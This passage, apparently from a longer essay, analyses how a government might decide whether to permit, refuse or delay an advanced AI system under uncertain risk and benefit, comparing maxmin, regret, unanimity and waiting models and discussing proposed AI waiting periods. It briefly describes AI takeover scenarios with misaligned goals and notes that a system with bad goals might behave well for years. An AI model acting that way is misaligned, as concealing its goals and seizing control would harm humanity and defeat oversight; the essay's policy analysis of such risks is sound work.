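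The same is true if the government averages the quantities instead of the values. Halfway between powerful and weak AI, p is 5.25%, b is 0.26 and k is 0.4, which makes permitting worth 1.158, well above the 0.964 for weak AI. In this model, the value of permitting is a product of three positive factors, each of which changes linearly between one set of quantities and another. Permitting is therefore never worth less at a point in between than at the worse of the two ends.

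So averaging can't restore the mixed case if the government has excluded it, or remove its influence if the government has included it. The government could replace the whole set with one weighted average. If weak AI and the mixed case were the only possibilities, it would permit AI as long as it gave the mixed case a weight below about 15%. But that is ordinary expected utility, which requires a defensible weight, and a government that turned to maxmin presumably didn't have one.

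### Evidence that could justify a link

The best argument for excluding the mixed case is that catastrophe and large benefits both depend on capability. In Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, AI causes extinction only if it can do all economically valuable work better than people and then takes over the important decisions. Explosive growth also requires both steps, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back.

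Growiec and Prettner assume that the world works this way, though, and have not observed it. They also leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, either of which could cause a catastrophe without a takeover. A capable system might also be dangerous and still do little good, because clinical trials and human review slow its benefits but wouldn't slow an engineered virus. The mixed case is therefore not absurd, even if danger and potential benefit have the same source.

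Alignment matters as much as capability because it determines whether an AI takeover is good or fatal. Growiec and Prettner illustrate this with invented probabilities for four events: AI that can replace human labour arrives, it takes over, its goals are misaligned from the start, and, if they are not, nobody can correct them when they go wrong later. If each event is 50% likely, the chance of extinction is 19% and the chance of a good takeover is 6%. If such AI is certain to arrive and 80% likely to take over, but each of the two alignment failures is only 10% likely, the chance of extinction is 15% and the chance of a good takeover is 65%.

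Suppose b is 0.5 after a good takeover and 0.02 in every other future without extinction, and AI doesn't affect other risks. The average b is then about 0.06 with the first set of probabilities and 0.39 with the second, so the cut-off risks are about 5% and 28%. The government should refuse in the first case and permit in the second, although the chance of extinction is similar in both. We can therefore infer little about b from an estimate of p alone, and anyone who wants to link them has to explain where the risk comes from.

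Data on development speed would also help. If developers who release systems faster also do less safety testing, and their systems are less reliable in use, that would support the hurried-development case. If the safest systems are also the most useful because customers can trust them, a low p would tend to go with a high b, and it would be more plausible that badly made systems are both dangerous and disappointing.

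Opinion surveys are a poor source of evidence on which combinations of risk and benefit are possible. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, gave 1,552 people information about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. People who read that a technology was riskier also judged it less beneficial, although the text hadn't mentioned its benefits. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments in AI. The correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts.

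These correlations compare people's answers, not possible worlds. Someone who dislikes AI may rate its risk high and its benefit low, however the two are actually related. If a government treated each person's pair of answers as a possible world, it would probably include many versions of the mixed case only because people gave such answers. The mixed case may still be possible, but its popularity in surveys is weak evidence for it.

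### Excluding a combination and reporting the result

We should exclude a combination from the admissible set only if someone can show that it conflicts with something we know, not just because it seems unlikely or no existing model produces it. The philosopher Betz proposes a similar test, under which a statement is a serious possibility if it is consistent with all background knowledge at the time.

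On its own, that test is very permissive. We know so little about future AI that almost any values of p, b and k are consistent with what we know, and a maxmin government that admitted them all would refuse nearly everything. So it seems fair to also ask anyone who includes a combination for a credible account of how it could come about. This is Gardiner's realism test, applied to combinations of values instead of single threats. The mixed case passes, because misuse could cause a catastrophe even if the benefits stay small. On present evidence, a maxmin government has to keep the mixed case in the set for a general system, and therefore has to refuse. It might be able to exclude the mixed case for a particular system, for example if tests showed that every use dangerous enough to matter also had large, quickly available benefits, but that would be hard to show.

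Reasonable people could still disagree about this, so an analyst shouldn't report the refusal as if it followed from the ranges alone. Betz argues that policymakers don't have to pick a single class of possibilities to consider. An analyst could therefore report both verdicts, permission if the only possibilities are powerful and weak AI as described, and refusal if the mixed case is also possible. The report should also state how bad the disputed combination has to be to change the answer. With p at 10% and a background risk of 5%, permission requires b to be at least 0.07 if AI removes 80% of other risks, 0.11 if it leaves them unchanged and 0.14 if it increases them by half.

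Those thresholds also suggest asking experts about AI's risks and benefits together. Forecasters usually estimate them separately, so their answers don't show how the two are related. An analyst could instead ask them to suppose that a system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and then to say how small its benefits could be and how much it could worsen other risks.

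## Why decision rules disagree once both sides are uncertain

A government that has settled which combinations of risk and benefit are possible still needs a rule for choosing between permitting and refusing. Sensible rules can lead to opposite decisions for the same set of combinations. They differ in how much weight good outcomes get, and in whether they are based on the worst case of each option or the worst case of the choice between them.

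### Four rules applied to the same numbers

Suppose p is between 0.5% and 10%, r between 1% and 20%, k between 0.5 and 0.8, and b between 0 and 0.5, and that every combination, which we call a world, is possible. The evidence doesn't support assuming that k is at least 0.5 for a general system, but starting with that assumption makes the disagreement easier to see.

A government that follows maxmin finds the worst world for each option separately. As in the insurance example, permitting is worth 0.81 at worst and refusing 0.80, so the government permits the system.

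A second government subtracts the value of refusing from the value of permitting within each world, then looks for the worst case. It permits only if no difference is negative. The lowest difference is −0.0945, so it refuses.

Under the unanimity rule, an option wins only if it is better in every world. The difference between the two options ranges from −0.0945 to +0.633, and it is largest when p is lowest and everything else is highest. Each option is therefore better in some worlds, so the rule leaves the choice undecided.

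Minimax regret uses the same differences but takes account of their size in both directions. A government that permits could fall short of the better option by at most 0.0945, while one that refuses could fall short by as much as 0.633. The rule is to choose the option with the smaller maximum shortfall, so the government permits.

### The worst case of an option and the worst case of the choice

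The first two governments both plan for the worst and agree on all the facts, but they differ over the background risk. The table changes only r and keeps p at 10%, k at 0.5 and b at 0, the values least favorable to permitting.

| Background risk (r) | Value of permitting | Value of refusing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8955 | 0.990 | −0.0945 |
| 10% | 0.855 | 0.900 | −0.045 |
| 18.2% | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0 |
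| 20% | 0.810 | 0.800 | +0.010 |

Each extra percentage point of background risk lowers the value of refusing by 0.01 but the value of permitting by only 0.0045, mainly because AI removes half of the added risk. Both options are therefore worth least when r is 20%, where AI protects just enough to offset its own danger. Permitting AI does the most harm when r is 1%, because AI then adds a 10% risk of its own and has almost no other risk to reduce. Maxmin compares the options in the last row of the table, and the second government's rule compares them in the first.

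This split can't occur when p is the only uncertain quantity. Refusing then has the same value in every world, so subtracting it doesn't change which world is worst. The two rules also agree if AI might make other risks worse. With k as low as −0.5, a high r reduces the value of permitting more than the value of refusing, so the worst world for the choice also has r at 20%, and both governments refuse.

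There are reasons to prefer each rule. In the first row, permitting lowers the value of the future by 0.0945, to 0.8955, which is still more than either option offers in the last row. Anyone who thinks a loss matters more when things are already going badly has a reason to prefer maxmin. But maxmin judges each option only by its worst case, however bleak that case is, which Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe as a central objection to the rule. A far-fetched fear about pandemics or war could therefore make a maxmin government very tolerant of AI. If r could be as high as 90%, permitting would be worth 0.495 at worst and refusing 0.10, so the government would permit the system unless p could be higher than about 82%.

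### When AI might not reduce other risks

If k could be anything from 0 to 0.8, with the other ranges unchanged, the worst case for permitting falls to 0.72 and the maxmin government switches to refusing. The other three verdicts don't change. This range for k is closer to the evidence, though even zero may be too high a lower bound.

Another rule, often called α-maxmin, counts the best case as well as the worst. It scores an option by

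α × (lowest expected value) + (1 − α) × (highest expected value),

where α is the weight on the worst case. At α = 1 this is maxmin. With k from 0 to 0.8, permitting is worth between 0.72 and 1.49, and refusing between 0.80 and 0.99. Refusing gets the higher score only if α is above about 86%.

| Rule | k from 0.5 to 0.8 | k from 0 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | Permit (0.81 against 0.80) | Refuse (0.72 against 0.80) |
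| Worst case of the difference | Refuse (−0.0945) | Refuse (−0.099) |
| Unanimity | Undecided (−0.0945 to +0.633) | Undecided (−0.099 to +0.633) |
| Minimax regret | Permit (0.0945 against 0.633) | Permit (0.099 against 0.633) |
| Weighted worst and best cases | Permit at any weight | Refuse only if the worst case gets more than about 86% |

So a government could be quite pessimistic and still permit AI. If it gave the worst case four times the weight of the best, permitting would score 0.874 and refusing 0.838. But this result depends on the possibility that AI makes the future 50% better. If b could be at most 0.05, refusing would score higher whenever the worst case got more than about 40% of the weight.

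### How regret depends on the best case

Minimax regret, unlike maxmin, depends on the top of the range for b as well as the bottom, because the regret of refusing is largest in the world where AI would have done the most good. The next table shows the regret of refusing for different upper limits on b. In both columns, the regret of permitting is 0.099.

| Highest admissible b | Regret of refusing, k from 0 to 0.8 | Regret of refusing, k known to be 0 |
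|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.155 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.251 | 0.094 |
| 0.5 | 0.633 | 0.488 |
| 1 | 1.110 | 0.980 |

In the middle column, the government permits AI even if it brings no benefit of its own, because AI might remove 80% of a 20% background risk, and that possibility is enough to make refusal the more regrettable option. If AI has no effect on other risks, the government permits it only if the highest admissible benefit, b, exceeds about 0.106, however unlikely a benefit that large may be.

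This makes regret a poor guide when the optimistic claims are speculative. With k from 0 to 0.8, a government that thought b could be 0.9 would permit a system even if p could be 100%, because the most it could regret losing is a future worth 0.99. Bostrom's suggestion that superintelligence could give people 1,400 years of life would decide the question under regret, though it makes no difference under maxmin. The most pessimistic assumptions have a similar influence under maxmin, so with either rule the government still has to argue about which extremes belong in the set.

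Regret also depends on which options are available, as Halpern and Leung (2018) point out in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*. Suppose someone proposes a rival AI design that would be worth 1.4 in the single world where the original system does worst (p at 10%, r at 20%, k and b at 0), and nothing in any other. The government wouldn't choose the rival, since it could regret that choice by more than 1.4. But in that one world, permitting the original system is now 0.68 worse than the best option, so the largest regret from permitting it rises from 0.099 to 0.68. The largest regret from refusing is still 0.633, so the government switches from permitting the original system to refusing it, because of a rival it wouldn't choose.

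Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats sensitivity to irrelevant alternatives, which most people would regard as a defect, as the sign that a chooser perceives ambiguity.

Halpern and Leung define regret a little differently. They compare an option with the best option in each state, such as one where a pandemic arrives that AI would have stopped, and then average over the states. In the illustrative model, the largest regret under their definition is 0.099 for permitting and 0.637 for refusing, so it also favors permitting.

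Halpern and Leung also suggest a way to limit the influence of far-fetched worlds. The chooser gives each probability distribution a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the regret under it by that weight. If the worlds behind the two largest regrets were the only ones possible, and the bad one had a weight of 1, the government would refuse whenever it gave the good one a weight below about 0.16. As evidence comes in, distributions that predicted it badly lose weight. This updating works well for repeated tosses of one coin, but they stress that it is appropriate only if the process behind the observations is stable. AI systems change with every generation, so the weights would be largely a matter of judgement.

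### The unanimity rule and the status quo

The unanimity rule avoids these troubles because it rarely favours either option. On the original ranges, with k at least 0.5, it would favour permission only if p could not exceed about 0.5%, and refusal only if p were at least 44%. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) also discusses a stricter rule, "interval dominance", under which an option wins only if its worst case is better than the other option's best case. If p could be at most 0.4%, permitting would be better in every world and would win under unanimity. Interval dominance would still leave the choice open, because permitting could be worth as little as 0.896 and refusing as much as 0.99, though never in the same world.

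Governments must choose even when their decision rule does not rank the options. In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed keeping the status quo unless an alternative is better under every admissible probability. Chambers and Melkonyan (2017), in *Ambiguity and the economic rhetoric of climate change*, describe this as "devil-you-know" conservatism and note that economists have used it to explain why people refuse to trade. Maxmin, by contrast, gives the status quo no special treatment.

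Chambers and Melkonyan show how much two decision rules can disagree. In their model, a planner compares business as usual with a climate policy over 100 years. In the bad case, the planet warms by more than 5°C, and business as usual leaves people with 22% less to consume than in the good case. The policy raises consumption by 20% in the bad case and lowers it by 2% in the good case. The probability of the bad case lies between 4% and 12%, and everyone agrees on that range, on the damage, and on how to value risk and the future.

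The policy is worth adopting if the probability of the bad case exceeds a threshold between 6.4% and 8.1%, depending on risk aversion. A planner who follows maxmin uses 12% and adopts the policy at once. A planner who follows Bewley's rule keeps business as usual, because the policy would have to be better at 4% too. At a moderate level of risk aversion, warming would have to destroy about 58% of consumption before the Bewley planner accepted any costly move towards the policy. A planner with a single estimate of 7.5% adopts the policy only at the higher levels of risk aversion.

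More disagreement among scientists widens the gap between the rules. If the range of probabilities expands in both directions, maxmin recommends acting in more cases and Bewley's rule in fewer. Chambers and Melkonyan connect this to two ideas of rational choice. Bewley's rule yields choices that the planner can convince other people are right, while maxmin requires only that other people can't convince the planner the choice is wrong. They don't favor either idea, and they suggest that policy advice based on any of these rules is partly rhetoric.

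#### What the status quo is for AI

The climate model has an obvious status quo, because people were already burning fossil fuels. AI has at least two candidates. One is continued development, since companies are already building more capable systems and in most places will carry on unless a government stops them. With this status quo, Bewley's rule permits the system in the illustrative model. The other candidate is the technology people have now, since the system doesn't exist yet and refusing it would leave them with what they have. The same rule and ranges then lead to refusal.

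The law sometimes sets the default. Chambers and Melkonyan quote a US executive order under which agencies adopt a regulation only after "a reasoned determination" that its benefits justify its costs. An agency that applied this order to AI would have to justify restrictions, so continued development would be the default. Drug regulators instead keep a medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. Either approach could serve as a model for AI, and the choice between them would matter more than a good deal of research on p. Bewley's rule doesn't determine which to use, because it takes the status quo as given.

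The default also changes as soon as someone releases the system. A government might refuse to permit a system before release because permission isn't better in every world. With the same evidence, it might then decline to withdraw the system once people depend on it, because withdrawal isn't better in every world either. Developers who expected this would have a strong incentive to release the system before the government decides.

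It seems best to treat the status quo as a question of who has the burden of proof, and to debate that openly. One could reasonably argue that anyone who wants to impose a risk of extinction on everyone should have to justify it. Restraint would then be the default, whatever companies are doing now. This is a moral argument that doesn't follow from the unanimity rule.

### Whether an undecided verdict allows either choice

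Another response is to give the status quo no special role and accept that both options are allowed. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) examines this view, under which an act is permissible as long as no alternative has a higher expected value under every reasonable assignment of probabilities. Its example is a choice between a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children and one that pays for bed nets against malaria. Saving lives looks far more valuable than granting wishes, but it also changes population size, economic growth and perhaps, very slightly, the risk of human extinction. Nobody knows whether these distant effects are good or bad, and they could easily outweigh the direct ones. If some reasonable assignment of probabilities favours the wishes, a donor who cares only about doing good isn't required to prefer the nets.

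Being undecided in this sense is different from being indifferent, because someone who finds two options equally good should switch to whichever one becomes slightly better. If we add 0.03 to the value of permitting AI in every world, the difference runs from −0.0645 to +0.663 on the original ranges, and the unanimity rule still doesn't rank the options. A small improvement to a system's safety or usefulness may therefore leave the decision unresolved.

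Mogensen acknowledges that the rule has faults, including one he takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. A person is offered two bets, one after the other. The first pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the second does the reverse, so taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if the probability of the claim is uncertain enough, neither bet is better than declining across the whole range of plausible probabilities, so the rule allows the person to decline both and miss the sure gain. A government that decides on AI systems one at a time could miss a sure gain in the same way by rejecting two systems whose risks offset each other.

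With more than two options, the rule can also allow an act that isn't best under any admissible probability. Suppose that permitting AI is worth 1.2 in one world and 0.7 in another, refusing is worth 0.9 in both, and a restrictive licence is worth 1.0 in the first and 0.75 in the second. The licence beats refusing in the first world and permitting in the second, so neither alternative beats it in both worlds. Yet either permitting or refusing has a higher expected value than the licence, whatever probabilities the government gives the two worlds.

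*Maximal cluelessness* claims only that the rule might be correct. Mogensen finds maxmin too restrictive because it requires people to act as if the worst admissible estimate were true. He thinks rationality may permit such extreme pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

An entry in a 2026 essay competition, *a note against the maximality rule*, applies the same rule to an AI pause. Suppose the chance that a pause would reduce existential risk is somewhere between 45% and 65%. The rule then allows supporting the pause, opposing it or ignoring it, because a pause looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other. The essay objects that most of the range is above 50%, which favours a pause, and the rule disregards this. The unanimity rule also disregards relevant information in the illustrative model, where the possible gain from permitting is more than six times the possible loss,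 since it would give the same answer if the sizes were reversed.

The objection is fair, but using the lean requires some way to weigh the worlds in the middle against those at the ends. A person who can defend such weights can use ordinary expected value. DiGiovanni (2025), whose series the essay criticises, argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that we can't have such weights, because we haven't conceived of many of the futures our actions might lead to. If DiGiovanni is right, the limits of −0.0945 and +0.633 are too precise, and the true range is wider.

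Even if both choices are allowed, a government can't simply pick one as a donor might pick a charity. It acts for people who disagree, and those who lose out can reasonably ask why it didn't choose differently. When neither choice is ruled out, the government can consider reasons that expected value leaves out, such as whether people consent to the risk and who would receive the benefits. If those reasons don't settle the matter, a legitimate vote seems better than an official's preference.

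### Worst-case reasoning about the difference one makes

The second government in the opening example asked how much worse its decision to permit could make things. That is a concern with the difference one makes, which *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues can conflict with a concern for how good the world is. The paper's argument about ambiguity uses two people and Ellsberg's two urns, except that the share of each colour in the second, ambiguous urn lies between 40% and 60%. Each person picks an urn to bet on. One wins if a black ball is drawn, and the other if a red one is. A winning bet on the first urn saves 10 lives, and a winning bet on the second does as much good as saving 10.5.

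A person who considers only the worst case for their own contribution picks the first urn, because it saves 5 lives in expectation, while the second might save as few as 4.2. If both people reason this way, exactly one of them wins and 10 lives are saved. If both had picked the second urn, exactly one would still have won, and they would have done the equivalent of saving 10.5 lives. Both can see this in advance, yet by avoiding ambiguity in their own contributions, they choose a result that is worse whatever happens.

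Governments could make the same mistake with AI. Two countries might each be deciding whether to approve an AI system. The first system would raise the value of the future by 0.03 if the next great danger is a natural pandemic and lower it by 0.01 if it is an engineered one, and the second would do the opposite. Each government sees a possible loss of 0.01 and refuses, although the two systems together would have added 0.02 in either case. The governments would have noticed this if they had assessed the systems jointly, and Greaves and colleagues agree that a group whose members care about the difference they make together can't defeat itself in this way. But then it is hard to say why the group should stop at two countries, and a group that includes everyone just cares about how good the world is.

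Greaves and colleagues show that people who dislike risk in the difference they make will sometimes choose an option that gives the world a worse spread of outcomes. They don't find the same fault in people who dislike ambiguity, so the case against the second government rests only on group decisions like the one with the urns. They also grant, for the sake of argument, that "doing nothing" is a clear enough idea to measure a difference from, which it isn't for AI. If the second government treated permission as its starting point, the worst case of switching to refusal would be −0.633, so it would permit. *Better difference-making views* makes the related objection that this kind of caution privileges a default option and may often lead to inaction, because almost anything a person does could backfire.

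A defender of the second government could reply that governments have duties besides making the world as good as possible. On this view, an official who authorises a system that kills everyone is responsible for the disaster in a way that an official who fails to prevent an equally bad pandemic is not. Greaves and colleagues leave room for this reply, because they claim only that such preferences aren't purely benevolent. But a government that refuses on these grounds should say that its reason is to avoid causing a catastrophe. It can't also claim that refusal is safer for its citizens, who would also die in a pandemic that the system would have stopped.

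## Waiting as a third choice

So far the government has had to permit a system or refuse it. It can also wait, and permit the system later if it turns out to be safe enough. Waiting keeps both options open. The government can later reverse a refusal, but it may not be able to withdraw a capable system once others have copied it or come to depend on it, and it could not reverse an extinction that the system caused.

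A government that would otherwise refuse loses very little by waiting, because waiting is refusal with a chance to reconsider. The loss is greater for a government that would otherwise permit, because waiting postpones the benefits and leaves people exposed for longer to any dangers that AI would have reduced.

### How ambiguity changes the value of waiting

Economists have studied a similar choice, in which a firm can make an irreversible investment now or keep the option of making it later. Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, examine how ambiguity affects the timing. In their example, an investor can pay 145 for a project that is worth 100 today. In each of the next two periods, its value rises or falls by 50%. The investor values a gain one period away at only a fifth of its size.

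Suppose the chance of a rise is known to be 1/2. Buying today would lose 45. If the value rises once, to 150, buying then would earn a profit of 5. A second rise would take the value to 225, for a profit of 80, so waiting after the first rise is worth 1/2 × 0.2 × 80 = 8. Since 8 is more than 5, the investor waits for the second rise.

Now suppose the chance of a rise could be either 1/2 or 1/4. A maxmin investor uses the lower chance to calculate the value of waiting, and gets 1/4 × 0.2 × 80 = 4. Buying after one rise still brings a certain 5, so the investor buys then, one period earlier than without the ambiguity. The ambiguity makes waiting less attractive, and buying removes the investor's exposure to it.

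This works only because the investor knows what the project is worth. If the project might be worth 10% less than it appears, buying after one rise could mean paying 145 for something worth 135. Waiting for a second rise is still worth at least 1/4 × 0.2 × 57.5, or about 2.9, so the investor goes back to waiting.

Miao and Wang prove more generally that if an irreversible step ends the uncertainty, more ambiguity leads the investor to take it sooner. If the investor also faces ambiguity about what comes afterwards, more ambiguity lowers the value of both acting and waiting, and the timing depends on which falls further. In one case they solve, where the project pays uncertain profits forever and the investor is equally unsure about all of them, more ambiguity delays the investment.

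Their example of a firm deciding whether to close is closer to the decision about AI. A firm that is unsure about its current business closes sooner, while one that is unsure about its outside opportunities stays open longer. Similarly, people who are mainly unsure how dangerous the world is without AI have a reason to launch it sooner, and people who are mainly unsure what happens after launch have a reason to wait.

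A time lag can also reverse the result. *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty* (Delaney, 2022) studies projects that pay a single sum some time after the decision. With the parameters from one of the paper's figures and a cost of 100, an investor who knows that the project grows by 10% a year buys when it is worth about 235. If it might instead shrink by 10% a year, a maxmin investor buys at about 116 if paid at once, but waits until it is worth about 315 if the payment comes ten years after the decision.

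Launching an advanced AI system would at first resolve very little of the uncertainty about it. A system with bad goals might behave well for years, and any system's effects on medicine or war would take time to appear. The familiar result that ambiguity hastens investment is therefore a poor guide to decisions about AI, unless the ambiguity is mostly about the dangers of going without it.

A maxmin chooser who waits for information may also abandon a good plan when the information arrives, as in the urn with 120 balls. Miao and Wang avoid this by specifying the range of probabilities one period at a time, which guarantees that the investor will still want to carry out the plan later. A government whose beliefs don't fit that structure could decide in advance which test results would lead it to permit a system.

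### When a falling AI risk is low enough

Suppose that safety research gradually reduces the risk of launching AI, while other dangers threaten humanity every year until the launch. Bostrom credits a minimalist model of this trade-off to Binder, who published it in 2021. The yearly background hazard is h, and the AI catastrophe risk p starts at p₀ and falls at rate λ. If the launch happens after t years, the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is

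e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−λt)).

Waiting slightly longer lowers the AI risk at a rate of λp. It also adds a hazard h, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded, and that has a probability of 1 − p. The gain and the loss are equal when λp = h(1 − p), so the best time to launch is when

p = h/(h + λ).

If p is already below that level, launching immediately is best.

| Starting risk (p₀) | Background hazard (h) | Safety progress (λ) | Launch when p reaches | Wait |
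|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 23 years |
| 10% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 38 years |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% | 10 years |
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 9.1% | 1 year |
| 10% | 1% | 1% | 50% | None |
| 20% | 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 30 years |
| 20% | 1% | 10% | 9.1% | 8 years |

The 23-year wait raises the chance of survival from 90% to almost 97%. The one-year wait raises it by only about 0.05 percentage points, so in that case it hardly matters whether the government waits.

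Pessimism about other dangers always shortens the wait, unless the wait is already zero. Pessimism about the starting risk lengthens it, provided the risk is high enough to make waiting worthwhile. Slower safety progress can lengthen or shorten the wait. In the table, the wait gets longer as λ falls from 10% to 2.5%, because the risk takes more time to come down, but gets shorter as λ falls further to 1%, because there is less to gain from waiting.

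A government that follows maxmin has to combine the highest possible h, the highest possible p₀ and the lowest possible λ, since each makes every launch date worse or leaves it unchanged. If h could be as high as 1% and λ as low as 1%, the government launches immediately at any starting risk up to 50%. It therefore accepts a much larger risk than the 10% that worst-case reasoning ruled out in the one-sided case.

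#### The assumptions behind the hurry

A hazard of 1% a year is extreme because it implies a 52% chance of catastrophe by 2100. The earlier illustrative figures of 5% and 20% correspond to about 0.07% and 0.3% a year. But the problem remains even at 0.3%. With λ at 1%, the best launch risk is then 23%, so a system with a 10% risk still goes ahead at once.

The hurry to launch comes mainly from the assumption that a successful launch ends the background hazard. Without a launch, this hazard stays constant, so catastrophe is certain eventually. In the model, it is therefore best to launch even a system with a 99% risk if there is no prospect of making it safer. The case for such a launch would be much weaker if humanity could reduce the background hazard by other means.

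Suppose instead that AI removes only the offset share k of the hazard. Over any fixed period, the dangers that AI can't reduce lower the value of every launch date in the same proportion, so they cancel out. The hazard that matters is kh, and the best launch risk becomes

p = kh/(kh + λ).

With h at 1%, λ at 10% and a starting risk of 10%, the wait is one year if AI removes the whole hazard, about seven years if it removes half, and 23 years if it removes a tenth. Pandemics and war are no reason to hurry if k is zero, and are another reason to wait if k is negative.

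This reverses the maxmin recommendation. The evidence on AI's effects doesn't guarantee a positive k for a general system, so a maxmin government can't count on AI to end the dangers of waiting and would need some other benefit to justify launching. With k at zero and a guaranteed b of 0.02, permission is justified only when p is below about 2%. If p starts at 10%, it takes 16 years to fall that far when λ is 10%, and about 160 years when λ is 1%. A government that has to plan for the slower rate would in effect refuse the system.

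The model also assumes that little of value happens before the launch, so it counts only whether humanity eventually reaches a good future. This seems reasonable if the future could last for millions of years, but it leaves out almost everything that matters to a patient waiting for a cure.

### Waiting when people are dying

Bostrom's timing model is about those patients, and about everyone else alive today. Instead of a hazard to humanity it uses the yearly death rate of individuals, which is 2.5% for someone with 40 years left. A successful launch cuts this to about 0.07%, the rate behind the 1,400-year life expectancy. In the simplest version, the best wait is

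t = (1/λ) × ln[p₀(m₀ + λ)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. Apart from the small correction for m₁, this is the same rule as before with the ordinary death rate in place of h.

The formula gives these waiting times:

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
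|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Most of the waits are shorter than ten years, and Bostrom finds the same pattern across a wider range of assumptions. Long waits are best only when the starting risk is very high and safety work makes moderate progress. With a starting risk of 10% and progress of 10% a year, he would launch at once, whereas someone concerned only with humanity's survival would wait 23 years if h were 0.1%. They differ about whose lives count, and safety research would not resolve that difference.

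Caring less about distant years usually makes Bostrom's waits longer. If people discount the future at 3% a year, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about two and a half years. But if life after launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the wait, since impatient people want those improvements soon.

#### When to pause, and what to test

Bostrom's more detailed models distinguish the time before advanced AI exists from the time between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built the system, because they can then study it directly and use it to help with the research. In his scenarios, progress is very rapid for a few weeks or months and fairly rapid for about another year, after which returns diminish. The best pause often begins once the system is built and lasts from a few months to a few years.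 In some scenarios, it is worth building the system faster to reach this productive stage sooner.

The recommendation depends on the assumption that this burst of progress will happen. Access to the real system could equally reveal problems that nobody knows how to solve. Bostrom partly allows for this in a model where developers don't know how risky their system is. The system's starting risk is one of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Developers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing the test.

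In that model, the best plan is a rule for deciding when to launch based on the test results. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it keeps failing. Bostrom notes that the tests are much better at identifying terrible systems than at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk. If the risk stayed the same between tests, it would take about 20 passes in a row to favour 10% over 20% by ten to one.

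### Who learns during a delay

In the simple models, AI gets safer as time passes. In practice, that depends on what people learn in the meantime and whether they have to use AI to learn it.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model strongly supports gradual adoption. Society learns over time whether the technology is harmful, and slow adoption leaves fewer industries stuck with it if it proves harmful. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, point out that learning in this model doesn't depend on anyone's decisions. They contrast it with a 2024 model by the economist Gans, in which society learns only by adopting the technology. If Gans's assumption fits AI, society would learn very little under a complete ban and more from limited use where mistakes can be reversed. Limited use could still fail to reveal dangers that appear only at a large scale.

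Koh and Sanguanmoo add the difficulty that the developer may learn things the regulator never sees. In their model, the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would, and nobody can reverse development. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will discover, or how quickly, and chooses the rule with the best worst-case result across every way the developer could learn.

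Under the best rule, the developer pays a fixed fee to take part, pays nothing extra for each further step, and may not go beyond a hard limit. Because extra steps are free up to the limit, the fee doesn't distort the developer's decision to stop. If the developer finds something alarming enough to stop early, the regulator would want to stop too.

The hard limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism". A developer who sees no disaster for another month becomes slightly more confident, which is enough for it to carry on but would not be enough to satisfy a regulator with the same evidence. Under weaker rules, such as a tax that rises steadily with the amount of research, this can continue and the regulator's losses can grow without bound. The danger is greatest when a technology's harms are rare and extreme, as with AI catastrophes, because long periods without a disaster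 look reassuring.

If the regulator is learning too, Koh and Sanguanmoo think it should move the limit, but only in response to its own beliefs about safety. The developer's growing confidence isn't a reason to raise it. A delay is therefore much more useful if independent evaluators can examine the system than if it only gives the developer time to become more confident that the system is safe.

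The result doesn't determine where the limit should start. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the developer and the regulator initially agree on one probability that the technology is harmful, so the only ambiguity is about later learning. A government with a wide range for that probability would have to deal with this initial ambiguity first.

### A waiting period of 60 to 90 days

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a short delay of this kind. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) calls for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. It proposes legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors.

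Under that limit, a developer that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. An agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026).

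The rule would slow AI down by only a few months, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland expects the 60-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both analyses use models from the AI Futures Project, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" in his September essay.

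#### What the pause would have to achieve

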